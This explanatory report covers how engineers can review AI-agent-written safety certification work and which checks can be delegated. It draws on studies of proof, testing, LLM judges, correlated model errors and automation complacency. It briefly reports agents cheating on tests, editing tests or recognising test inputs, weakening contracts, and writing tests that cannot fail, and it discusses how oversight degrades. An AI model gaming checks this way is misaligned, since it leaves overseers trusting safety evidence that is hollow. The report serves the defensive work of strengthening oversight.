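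The analyst names an outcome, such as a diverted flight. An LLM returns a list of contributing factors, such as weather, flight phase and failed components, with a short account of how they led to that outcome. The analyst also sees the most similar real reports and a plausibility score, then decides whether to keep the scenario.

HaGen scores a scenario by checking which combinations of its factors have occurred before with the same outcome. For each combination size, it calculates the share that has occurred at least once, then adds up the shares. Suppose a scenario combines icing with a failed flight computer and ends in an emergency landing. If each factor has led to such a landing before, but never the two together, the scenario scores 1 for the single factors and 0 for the pair, out of a possible 2. A low score may therefore mean that the scenario is far-fetched, or that it is the new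 combination an analyst would most want to know about.

Mascia and colleagues tested three small models in 12 set-ups. Depending on the set-up, between 4% and 98% of the outputs were invalid, for example because they gave an outcome that nobody had asked for. In the set-up they chose as best overall, 13% were invalid. A second version, HaGen+, uses a search algorithm to choose the factors and the LLM only to write the account. It produced no invalid outputs.

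The team judged realism by comparing each scenario with the closest of 1,993 real reports it had set aside. In the chosen set-up, each scenario and its closest report shared on average a little under half of their combined factors. This result was not statistically different from that of older methods that do not use an LLM. No safety expert rated the scenarios, so the study cannot show how many of them an analyst should accept. The reports also come mostly from people who survived, so catastrophic events are under-represented.

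The team itself places HaGen at EASA's Level 1A, augmentation, because an expert reviews, classifies and accepts every scenario before it enters any certification document. The team says formal acceptance would still require validation on real certification programmes. The label is reasonable for the intended use. But an analyst who accepts 50 scenarios in a row without much thought has in effect left the decisions to the tool, even though HaGen would still be classified as Level 1A.

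### Why the reviewer should judge first

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI's draft narrows what the reviewer thinks of. The reviewer works within the draft's categories, and checking its contents uses up the time for finding omissions. An engineer who finds a hazard the AI did not list may also doubt their own judgement. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

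The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let q_h be the share of safety issues that an engineer would find alone, q_AI the share that the AI finds, and a the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives these effects. If the engineer reviews the AI's draft and keeps all its correct findings, the share they find between them is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × q_h

Siddique assumes that q_h is 85%, q_AI is 65% and a is about 0.1. The result is 68%, well below the 85% the engineer would find alone. Under similar assumptions, the result is 90% if the engineer analyses the system first and then asks the AI for gaps.

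None of these values comes from measurements of safety engineers, and 0.1 seems pessimistic, since it means that a reviewer finds only about 9% of what the AI missed. The formula is more useful for working out a break-even point. With the same shares for the engineer and the AI, the engineer has to keep about two thirds of their ability to do as well as they would alone. Experiments would have to show whether reviewers manage that, but working in the other order avoids much of the risk. For a hazard rating this takes very little work, because the reviewer only has to write down three classes and a reason for each before opening the draft.

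### What to check in each work product

The same approach works for other work products, although the reviewer has to decide different things beforehand. The procedure below is an engineering judgement based on the errors described above.

| Work product | Decide before opening it | Compare it with | Errors to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The worst driving situation, and its three classes | The vehicle's design and a list of operating situations | Missing situations, lost context, controllability rated too low |
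| Requirement | What it must limit, by how much and under what conditions | The hazard analysis | Dropped conditions, wrong units, wording that permits more than intended |
| Code | The inputs and timings most likely to break it | The requirement and the software architecture | Wrong signs, states that never reset, functions nobody asked for |
| Test | The cases it needs, with the correct result for each | The requirement | Results copied from the code, missing limits, tests that cannot fail |
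| Trace link | Which tests would prove the requirement | The full text at both ends | Items that share words but not meaning, requirements without a real test |

For the front-wheel-drive car's hazard analysis, the reviewer writes "S3, E4, C2: motorway, heavy traffic, braking may not be enough" and then finds that the agent's draft says C1 instead of C2. The reviewer should then compare the reasons for the two ratings. If the agent's reason would apply equally well at 20 km/h, the agent has probably ignored the speed. If both reasons seem sound, a third engineer or a test with drivers should settle the rating. The reviewer should not just average the two ratings or defer to the draft.

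A small change in a requirement's wording can matter a great deal. TL-12 should say that the limiter brings excess torque back within 20 newton metres of the driver's request in 50 milliseconds. If the agent's draft says instead that the limiter "shall begin to reduce the torque within 50 milliseconds", a limiter that starts at 49 milliseconds and takes another second to bring the torque back would comply. A reviewer who has already written down "back within the margin, 50 milliseconds after the excess begins" will notice the difference more easily.

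The limiter is supposed to act after three readings in a row above the margin. Before opening the agent's code, the reviewer might note that a single good reading should reset the count to zero. If the code never resets the counter, three separate noise spikes over an hour will trigger the limiter. Each line can look correct because the fault is the missing reset.

A reviewer of agent-written tests needs to work out some of the expected results by hand. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), slides from a company that sells such a system, gives the example of an LLM-written test for a function that converts a sensor reading to a temperature. The test gets its expected temperature by calling that same function, so the two values always match and the test never fails. A reviewer can catch this flaw by asking where each expected value came from.

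Trace links need a different kind of attention because agents may propose too many of them. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which hazards lead to which losses in five example systems. GPT-4o found every link in the published answers, but for a radiation therapy machine, only half of the links it proposed were in those answers. The team argues that the published answers had missed some of the extra links, and at least one of its examples is convincing.

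A false link between a requirement and a test is harder to spot than a missing one, which the report shows as a requirement without a test. Suppose the agent links requirement TL-12 to a test called "torque limit, 50 ms" that only checks whether a warning lamp comes on. The report will show TL-12 as tested, and the reviewer will have to open the test to see that it doesn't measure torque.

### Looking for what is missing

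A reviewer who works through a draft from top to bottom will mostly find errors in what the draft contains. Finding omissions requires a separate search with its own scheduled time, and this search works better with a method than with a general instruction to think about what else could happen.

One source of questions is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It takes each command in a system and considers four ways in which the command could be unsafe. For the limiter's command to reduce torque, the questions are:

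- What if the limiter does not give the command when it should? The car accelerates against the driver's wishes.
- What if it gives the command when it should not? The car loses power, perhaps while overtaking a lorry.
- What if the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? The car may surge forward before the limiter acts.
- What if the command stops too soon or lasts too long? The torque rises again, or the car stays slow after the fault has passed.

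An agent asked about unintended acceleration might leave out loss of propulsion, which Becker and colleagues rated ASIL D, the same as uncontrolled acceleration. A reviewer who adds it will also see why a limiter that reacts to electrical noise is dangerous as well as annoying.

Reviewers can also find gaps by combining conditions systematically. Becker and colleagues first listed driving situations from experience, as the industry usually does. They then broke these down into variables such as speed, traffic, visibility and road surface, and generated every combination. Comparing the two sets revealed situations the experts had missed. A script can generate the combinations, but people have to decide which ones matter.

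The volume of output can become a problem. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that lead to them. Their study also gives some reason to worry about reviewers' attention. Of the 50 scenarios that GPT-4o wrote for an aircraft's wheel brakes, 22 concerned hazards from other systems that appeared in its examples, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 "correct and useful". The team defends this on the grounds that a scenario need not involve a particular command, but a safety engineer working on brakes has no use for a scenario about a satellite. Reviewers should first check whether each suggested hazard belongs to the system they are assessing.

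### Labelling and tracing what the agent made

Siddique observes that a failure analysis containing an engineer's own reasoning can look identical on paper to an AI's list that somebody tidied up. An assessor cannot tell from the text which one they are reading, so the team has to record how each analysis was produced.

Seres makes the same point for projects under DO-178C and ECSS, the European standards for space projects. If nobody marks which requirements, code and tests came from an LLM, the team cannot show that people checked the output of an unqualified tool. He wants teams to keep everything the AI generates traceable and record a review status for each item. Otherwise the tool would need qualification, which he considers infeasible for LLMs at present. His company benefits from this advice, but the advice follows from the DO-178C rules described earlier.

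A useful label for the revised TL-12 would identify the agent's run, the version of the hazard analysis it read, the person who wrote the prompt and the person who reviewed the result. It would also show whether the reviewer formed a judgment before seeing the draft. Any later edit, even a seemingly trivial correction by the agent, should reset the status to "not reviewed". Recording who wrote the prompt matters at DAL A and B, where a second engineer should verify the work.

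The label is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose the team discovers in March that the agent read the wrong version of the hazard analysis in some of its January runs. An engineer can use the labels to list every requirement, function and test from those runs in a few minutes, so the team doesn't have to recheck everything from January or guess what was affected. The same search works if the supplier reports a fault in a particular version of the model.

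The label should also follow the item into other documents, because a safety analysis pasted into a report without its label looks like settled fact. If a second agent bases a requirement on an unreviewed hazard rating, the requirement is also in doubt, and whoever approves it needs to know that.

An agent can flag some of the parts of its output that need checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives instructions for an LLM that performs hazard analysis. The model must give its confidence in each hazard with a reason, flag anything it inferred, and mark every standard it cites for checking. It must also never present its analysis as ready for certification. LLMs are known to invent citations, and the marked ones are easy to check. The confidence levels are less reliable because they are the model's own claims. An engineer could use them to decide what to read first, but not what to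 skip.

### When is a sample enough?

Reading everything takes time, so a team with thousands of agent-made items will want to check a sample. A sample is a good way to measure how often the agent makes mistakes, but it often misses rare ones. If an agent drafts 200 requirements and two are wrong, a random sample of 20 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two.

An error-free sample can also come from a set that contains errors. If an engineer checks n random items and finds no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 trace links pass this check, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 50 false links in a set of 5,000. That rate would be acceptable in a summary of meeting notes, but not in the links that show which safety requirements the team has tested.

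A person should read every item when a single error could reduce the protection against a hazard and no independent check covers the items they would otherwise leave unread. That means reading every hazard rating, every safety requirement, the code that implements it, the tests that count as evidence, and the links between them. For airborne code, DO-178C allows a person to review a sample only if qualified tools check the rest.

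A sample can be enough in three situations:

- The items support no safety claim, such as search results or a first sorting of regulations.
- A reliable check already covers every item, and the sample only confirms that the check works. For example, a script compares all the version numbers with the database, and an engineer repeats 30 of the comparisons by hand.
- Someone has already reviewed every item, and a second person wants to know how careful that review was.

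The engineer should choose items at random within each type, then add more from the groups most likely to contain errors, such as hazards rated QM or ASIL A where injuries could be fatal. The first 20 pages of a document are a bad sample because an agent may handle the start of a long task better than the end.

The team should also decide beforehand how to respond if the sample contains an error. LLM mistakes often come in groups, because one misread instruction can affect every item in a run. If the engineer finds a requirement that gives torque in the wrong unit, correcting only that requirement would leave any similar errors in place, so someone should read every requirement from that run.

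## Can other software, or a second AI, do part of the review?

Agents write faster than people can read, so a team that reads every safety requirement and all the code behind it will soon have a backlog. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should hand most of this reading to other agents.

### The argument against human code review

Monperrus first claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply and at higher volume. Teams review code to find defects, enforce a common style, pass on knowledge and keep one another informed. He argues that people are poor at finding defects because they mostly comment on surface problems and miss deep errors in logic. Review also takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and an author often waits more than a day for comments. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history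 together, at any hour.

Monperrus's second claim is that letting agents write code and requiring people to review it is a dead end. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error. The reviewer approves them because they look right and the tests pass, and the review queue grows as the agents get faster. He would have an independent agent review the code and call in a person only when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

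The paper is an argument and contains no new experiment. Part of its evidence is that the best agents solve over 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. But an agent solves such a task by writing code that passes the project's tests, which is weak evidence of how well it would review someone else's code. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with models whose answers vary from run to run.

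Besides finding defects, a certification review must be independent for the more critical items, have a person or company accountable for the result, and give the applicant evidence that an authority will accept. An agent's report that it found no defects is poor evidence unless the applicant can show how often the agent misses them.

Monperrus accepts much of this and keeps human approval for "regulated code paths where a named human must bear legal accountability", which would include the torque limiter. His second claim is still uncomfortable for certification. DO-178C lets an applicant leave an agent unqualified because people verify its output, and if those people only glance at it, the output has not been verified. It therefore makes sense to give software the checks it does well, so that people have time to do the rest properly.

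### What static analysis and proof can settle

A static analyser examines code without running it and applies the same rules to every line. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for a short program that complied fully with MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems. The analyser found 13 to 67 violations in each program. The models are now old and each wrote only one program, but code still needs to be checked against a standard even when the model was asked to follow it.

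Formal proof can establish much more. Engineers write a contract for a function, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets it. A contract for part of the torque limiter might look like this in ACSL, a specification language for C:

```
/*@ requires 0 <= request <= 400;
    ensures  count >= 3 ==> \result <= request + 20; */
int limit_torque(int request, int torque, int count);
```

Like Soteria's tool contracts, this one has an assumption (the "requires" line) and a promise (the "ensures" line). Here, the driver requests between 0 and 400 newton metres. Once three readings in a row have been too high, the function must return a torque no more than 20 above the request. If P is the assumption and Q the promise, the tool proves that

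for every input x, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

A test tries one request, say 100 newton metres, while the proof covers every request in the range.

The proof covers only the contract, which has three gaps. The contract assumes that the request is never negative, so the proof does not apply when the car reverses. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy the contract, but the car would never move. The contract also does not specify how quickly the three readings arrive, so the limiter could miss its 50-millisecond deadline even with a perfect proof. An engineer can find all three gaps by comparing the contract with the requirement, but the proof tool can't, because it takes the contract as given.

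Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues tried this approach on two safety-critical modules from Scania trucks (*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, 2026). One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and the other blocks the gearbox valves when the engine might overspeed. Each module went through a compiler, a proof tool, a static analyser for the MISRA-C rules, and a new checker called VerNFR.

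VerNFR detects forbidden calls that the proof can miss. A function can satisfy its contract and still call a function in another module that it should never call, as long as the call doesn't affect anything the contract mentions. Engineers list the outside functions a module may call, and VerNFR reports calls to any others. It also looks for variables that the code reads before giving them a value. It does not yet check whether the module makes its outside calls in the right order.

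The proof tool proved everything required of the two modules that Scania's engineers had written, but the static analyser reported rule violations, so the toolchain classed both modules as "not verified". Amilon and colleagues believe the violations reflect Scania's own adaptations of MISRA-C, not unsafe code. A person who knows those adaptations would have to decide whether that is true of each violation.

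The team then had two language models write the same modules, and reports six of the results:

| Module | Model | Proof | MISRA-C rules | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (two versions) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (two versions) | Ran out of time | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | Ran out of time | Failed | Passed |

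All six versions compiled. The proof tool timed out after 600 seconds on each steering-fluid version, although it had proved the human-written module in about eight seconds. A timeout leaves open whether the code is correct. The trials are preliminary, and two modules are far too few to estimate a success rate. But the trials show that an LLM can write a real automotive module that passes every check in the chain, and that such a chain can block code it cannot verify.

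Proof mostly moves the human work rather than removing it. Writing the specifications and getting the existing code through the checks took about two person-weeks per module. The steering-fluid module had 271 lines of contracts for 88 lines of C, so the reviewer has more to read than before. The advantage comes later, when an agent rewrites the code. Even after twenty rewrites, the same contracts apply, and a person needs to review them again only when the requirement changes.

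Amilon and colleagues also had trouble writing the steering-fluid contracts because the written requirements were poor. They resolved the ambiguities by looking at the existing code. This is natural with an old module, but a contract taken from the code may contain the code's mistakes, and the proof will then succeed despite them. The risk is greater if an agent drafts both the contract and the code. The contract is a safety requirement in another notation, so it needs the same review.

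### Tests that an agent writes

Most teams will rely on tests for much of what they cannot prove. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how good agents' tests are. Its benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, takes requirements from eight open-source projects. The agent writes a test from a requirement without seeing the code that implements it. The researchers run the test on the real code and then on copies that each contain one small planted fault, such as a shifted limit or a missing call. They count a test as adequate if it passes on the real code and catches every fault that the developers' own test catches.

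OpenAI's Codex running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the most passing tests, with passes on 82.8% of the 2,051 requirements the researchers tried. But only 33.8% of its tests were adequate, a strict standard that a test fails if it misses a single fault. No other combination of agent and model did better than 35.9%. When the researchers accepted tests that caught 95% of the faults, the share rose only to 53.9%.

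About 78% of this agent's inadequate tests ran a faulty line and still passed because they didn't check enough of the result. DO-178C certification requires coverage figures, but these only show which code the tests ran, so an agent could reach full coverage with tests that detect few faults.

Nearly all of the inadequate tests missed something the requirement didn't state. In one group of 17 scenarios, the requirement named a few fields of a server's response, but the developers' test compared the whole response. When one of the researchers made this explicit in the requirement, the number of adequate tests rose from 2 to 14. The researcher already knew what the developers' test checked, so a team without that knowledge should expect a smaller improvement. Using a more expensive model helped much less than clarifying the requirement. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much as GPT-6 Luna and gained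 three percentage points.

These were ordinary software projects, and developers' tests are not always complete. Safety requirements are also usually more precise than the benchmark's scenarios. Still, the result is a good reason to plant faults in the code and count how many an agent's tests catch before trusting those tests.

The agents in the benchmark at least could not see the code. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading can appear in both. An agent that considers only forward driving, as in the earlier torque limiter example, will write a comparison that fails in reverse and tests that don't cover reverse, so every test passes.

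*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) contains real examples of this. In one, a function must keep a number between a lower and an upper limit, but the model's code did not reject a lower limit larger than the upper one. The task did not state that rule, and a model that chooses its own test cases never tries such input either. Writing the tests in a separate session, as the torque limiter's corrected plan requires, stops the agent from copying the code's behaviour, but the model can still make the same assumption twice. The person who approves the tests should therefore list the cases independently.

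Models write worse tests when they are shown faulty code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that worked from faulty code wrote more tests that confirmed the fault (3.84% on average) than tests that exposed it (2.98%). Coverage is little help in telling these apart because, as *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) points out, high coverage of faulty code doesn't necessarily mean that the tests will detect the fault.

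An agent can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, the research organisation METR estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. A passed test is therefore weak evidence by itself. Someone has to find out how the agent passed, for instance by checking that it did not edit the test or write code that recognises the test's inputs.

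### A language model as the reviewer

Some review requires judging an argument, which neither a proof nor a test can do. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models review assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability. The study used three safety cases (for a lane management system, part of a self-driving system and a drug infusion pump) and one security case for a messaging server.

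Four models reviewed each case against four criteria, such as whether every claim has supporting evidence. The team used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

Yu and colleagues could not calculate what share of the flaws a model found or how many of its complaints were false, because there was no public set of correct reviews to compare with. The best average score was 1.95, from DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. With the same prompts, its average score for usefulness alone was about 2.7. These scores are one person's opinion of whether a review reads well and is helpful, and such a review can still miss an important flaw.

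The examples are more informative than the scores. The infusion pump's case used the label G3 for two different claims, an unsupported one about overinfusion and a properly supported one about underinfusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support. GPT-4.1 found every repeated label in one of its reviews, but no model did so consistently, and all four overlooked some unsupported claims. They also raised objections about documents that the case mentioned but that they had not been given.

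The models also rated the cases themselves, but they hardly agreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is a rough measure with only four cases, but an applicant could not credibly tell an authority that a case had passed a review when the verdict depended so much on which model gave it.

All four models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But a short script can find every repeated label and list every claim with nothing beneath it, so using an LLM for these checks would be wasteful. An LLM reviewer is better used for questions a script can't answer, such as whether a test report supports the claim above it, with a person deciding what to do about each answer.

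### When two checkers miss the same defects

No checker is reliable alone, so one remedy is to use several. Monperrus proposes a group of agents, perhaps based on different models, that must all agree before anyone merges the code. This helps less if the agents miss the same defects.

Let m be the share of defects that the first checker misses, and c the share of those that the second checker also misses. Together they miss

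m × c

Suppose each checker misses 20% of all defects. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second misses half of what the first missed (c = 0.5), they miss 10%. If it misses everything the first missed (c = 1), they miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Out of 1,000 defects, 40, 100 or 200 get through. Each checker's own miss rate is 20% in all three cases, so testing the checkers separately doesn't show which case applies.

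Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Other things being equal, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. Buying the reviewing model from another supplier is therefore sensible, but does not make it independent.

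The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. Similarly, an LLM that reviews code could approve a misreading of a requirement if it misread the requirement the same way.

Newer studies also found that models often share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four of its models were wrong on 6 of 46 difficult questions, though that sample is small. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also gave their shared wrong answers confidently, so asking how sure they were would not have exposed the errors.

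These figures measure how often models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so none of them is a value of c, which is about how often both overlook the same defect. Answering a legal question is also very different from reviewing a brake controller. A team can estimate c for its own checkers by planting defects and counting how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches.

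A second check can help even when it shares some errors with the first. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested the old idea of running several programs written from one specification side by side and having them vote. It used 48 versions written by agents. Their faults were correlated, but groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single version. About two thirds of the possible groups had no observed failures, but someone choosing a group at random would not know beforehand whether it was one of them.

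The rule for combining the answers also matters. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Majority voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives, and in a safety review that may be the only answer that flags reverse driving. NVIDIA plans to combine several models' votes within its layered review to reduce false alarms, and would need to check how many reports of real defects the voting also discards. Monperrus's rule is safer because a single objection stops the code, but the false alarms add up and people have to read them all.

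### Which checks can a team hand over?

A check is a good candidate for delegation if someone can state exactly what it covers and measure how often it fails. The rough division of today's tools below applies that criterion. It is an engineering judgement and does not come from any standard.

| Check | What can do it | Conditions | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rules, version numbers, repeated labels | Static analyser or script | Qualified where the rules require it | Deciding on exceptions |
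| Whether code meets its contract | Proof tool | Someone other than the code's author has reviewed the contract | The contract, and anything it leaves out, such as timing |
| Whether code passes its tests | Automatic test run | Locked tests written from the requirement, which catch planted faults | The list of cases, the expected results and how the agent passed |
| Looking for further defects | LLM reviewer | A different model from the author's, with no power to edit or approve | The full review, done as if the LLM had found nothing |
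| Whether a requirement, hazard rating or safety argument is right | No tool alone | An LLM may raise questions | The decision and the signature |

In all of these cases, the agent must not be able to change the checker, its settings or its reports. If an agent can weaken a contract, doing so will be much easier than correcting the code. The team should also repeat its measurements when the supplier changes the model, because a reviewer that caught 45 of 50 planted defects before the change may miss different ones afterward.

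For the torque limiter, these checks could search for rule violations, compare version numbers and rerun tests so that the engineer doesn't have to. The engineer would still read the code, because it is rated ASIL D, but could spend most of the review on the contract, the test cases and the 50-millisecond figure.

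## How well do people oversee agents, and how can that be shown to an authority?

When software takes over routine checks, people are left with the hardest judgements and get less practice at making them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators lose skill and awareness of the situation as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. An engineer who has spent two years only approving torque limiters written by an agent will probably be slower to notice a sign error than one who still writes them.

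No published experiment seems to have measured how well people who review certification evidence oversee agents. The closest studies come from medicine, driving and ordinary software development.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology for automation bias. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM agent's answer with the sources it cited. The physician judged whether each source supported the agent's answer and could then change their own answer.

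The agent raised physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing its advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the agent was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the cited sources supported the agent's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

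The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing citations at random, so the questions where wrong answers had convincing citations may also have been harder. The pattern still matters for certification, where nearly every item cites another. A wrong hazard rating looks more trustworthy with "hazard analysis, version 4" cited beside it, even if version 4 gives a different rating.

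People do not always follow an AI when it is wrong. In a randomised trial with pathologists, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations counted as harm from adopting its error. That is 10% of the AI's errors. It is only 0.2% of all observations, mostly because the AI was seldom wrong.

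### Looking where the agent points

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted defects. Those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised and commented mostly on the places it pointed to. Those who started without a review varied much more in where they looked. The ChatGPT review did not help developers find more of the serious defects.

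A current model would point reviewers to better places than ChatGPT did in 2024, but the narrowing of attention is a problem even with a good model because it weakens independence. Two engineers who start from the same AI review will tend to search the same lines, so the second will add less than an independent reviewer would. This is another reason to have reviewers form their own view before they read the agent's.

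### Losing track, and losing skill

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what it implies for the next step. Automation can reduce it, as Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed in a 1995 experiment in which people made navigation decisions with help from a simulated expert system. Those who had mostly watched the system decide understood less of the situation, and people with low awareness took longer to decide once the system failed.

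Skill can decline too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It is still the closest parallel to an engineer's review, since both jobs are largely about noticing things that are easy to miss.

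### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing the automated system that drove the car, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published findings about both the operator and the company in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

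The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her correctly. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

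The board also found that Uber's poor assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras that filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and its own system held back hard braking for a second, partly to let the operator take over. (NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.)

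The NTSB regards prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and it cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operator broke company rules by watching a show at the wheel, and most engineers would never do anything like that. An engineer who has found nothing wrong in 200 trace links still faces a milder form of the same problem, but has hours to think instead of seconds.

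The findings about the company apply more directly. Uber relied on a person as its last safeguard and hardly checked whether that person was doing the job. A manufacturer that names a reviewer for every agent-written item but never checks how that person reviews is in much the same position. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

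### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than people can follow, so people approve by habit. They also practise the underlying work less, lose skill and awareness, and become worse at spotting the errors that matter. This decline may then affect the agents too. If developers train new models on users' approvals, a tired person's quick approval counts as success, and the models learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

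The studies behind this argument include the bowel examinations, the navigation experiment, interviews with developers who took shortcuts in checking agents, and recordings that showed weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. None of them followed engineers through months of supervising agents to test whether they became worse at it. It is reasonable to infer that they would, because a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as an author. The feedback through training is more speculative. Its parts are plausible, but none of the cited studies observed the whole loop.

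Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. This is the weakest of their three replies because it relies heavily on self-reports and the essay study. Only a long-term study could settle the matter.

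Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader. The physicians' response to citations supports this point. Better tools also do not stop reviewers from working too long without a break.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, that current rules require oversight, and that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if those people prefer fluent answers to correct ones.

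They recommend several remedies that a certification team could adopt without waiting for more research. Engineers could regularly do the task without the agent, take turns reviewing, and take enforced breaks. Nobody should review an output if they benefit from its approval, which would rule out a project manager with a deadline.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

The remedies take time, and agents tend to create more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

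By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share it merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. By these measures, the company doubled its output with little loss of quality.

The review figures look different:

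| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Combined with the higher volume, this increased the number of unreviewed pull requests about ninefold.

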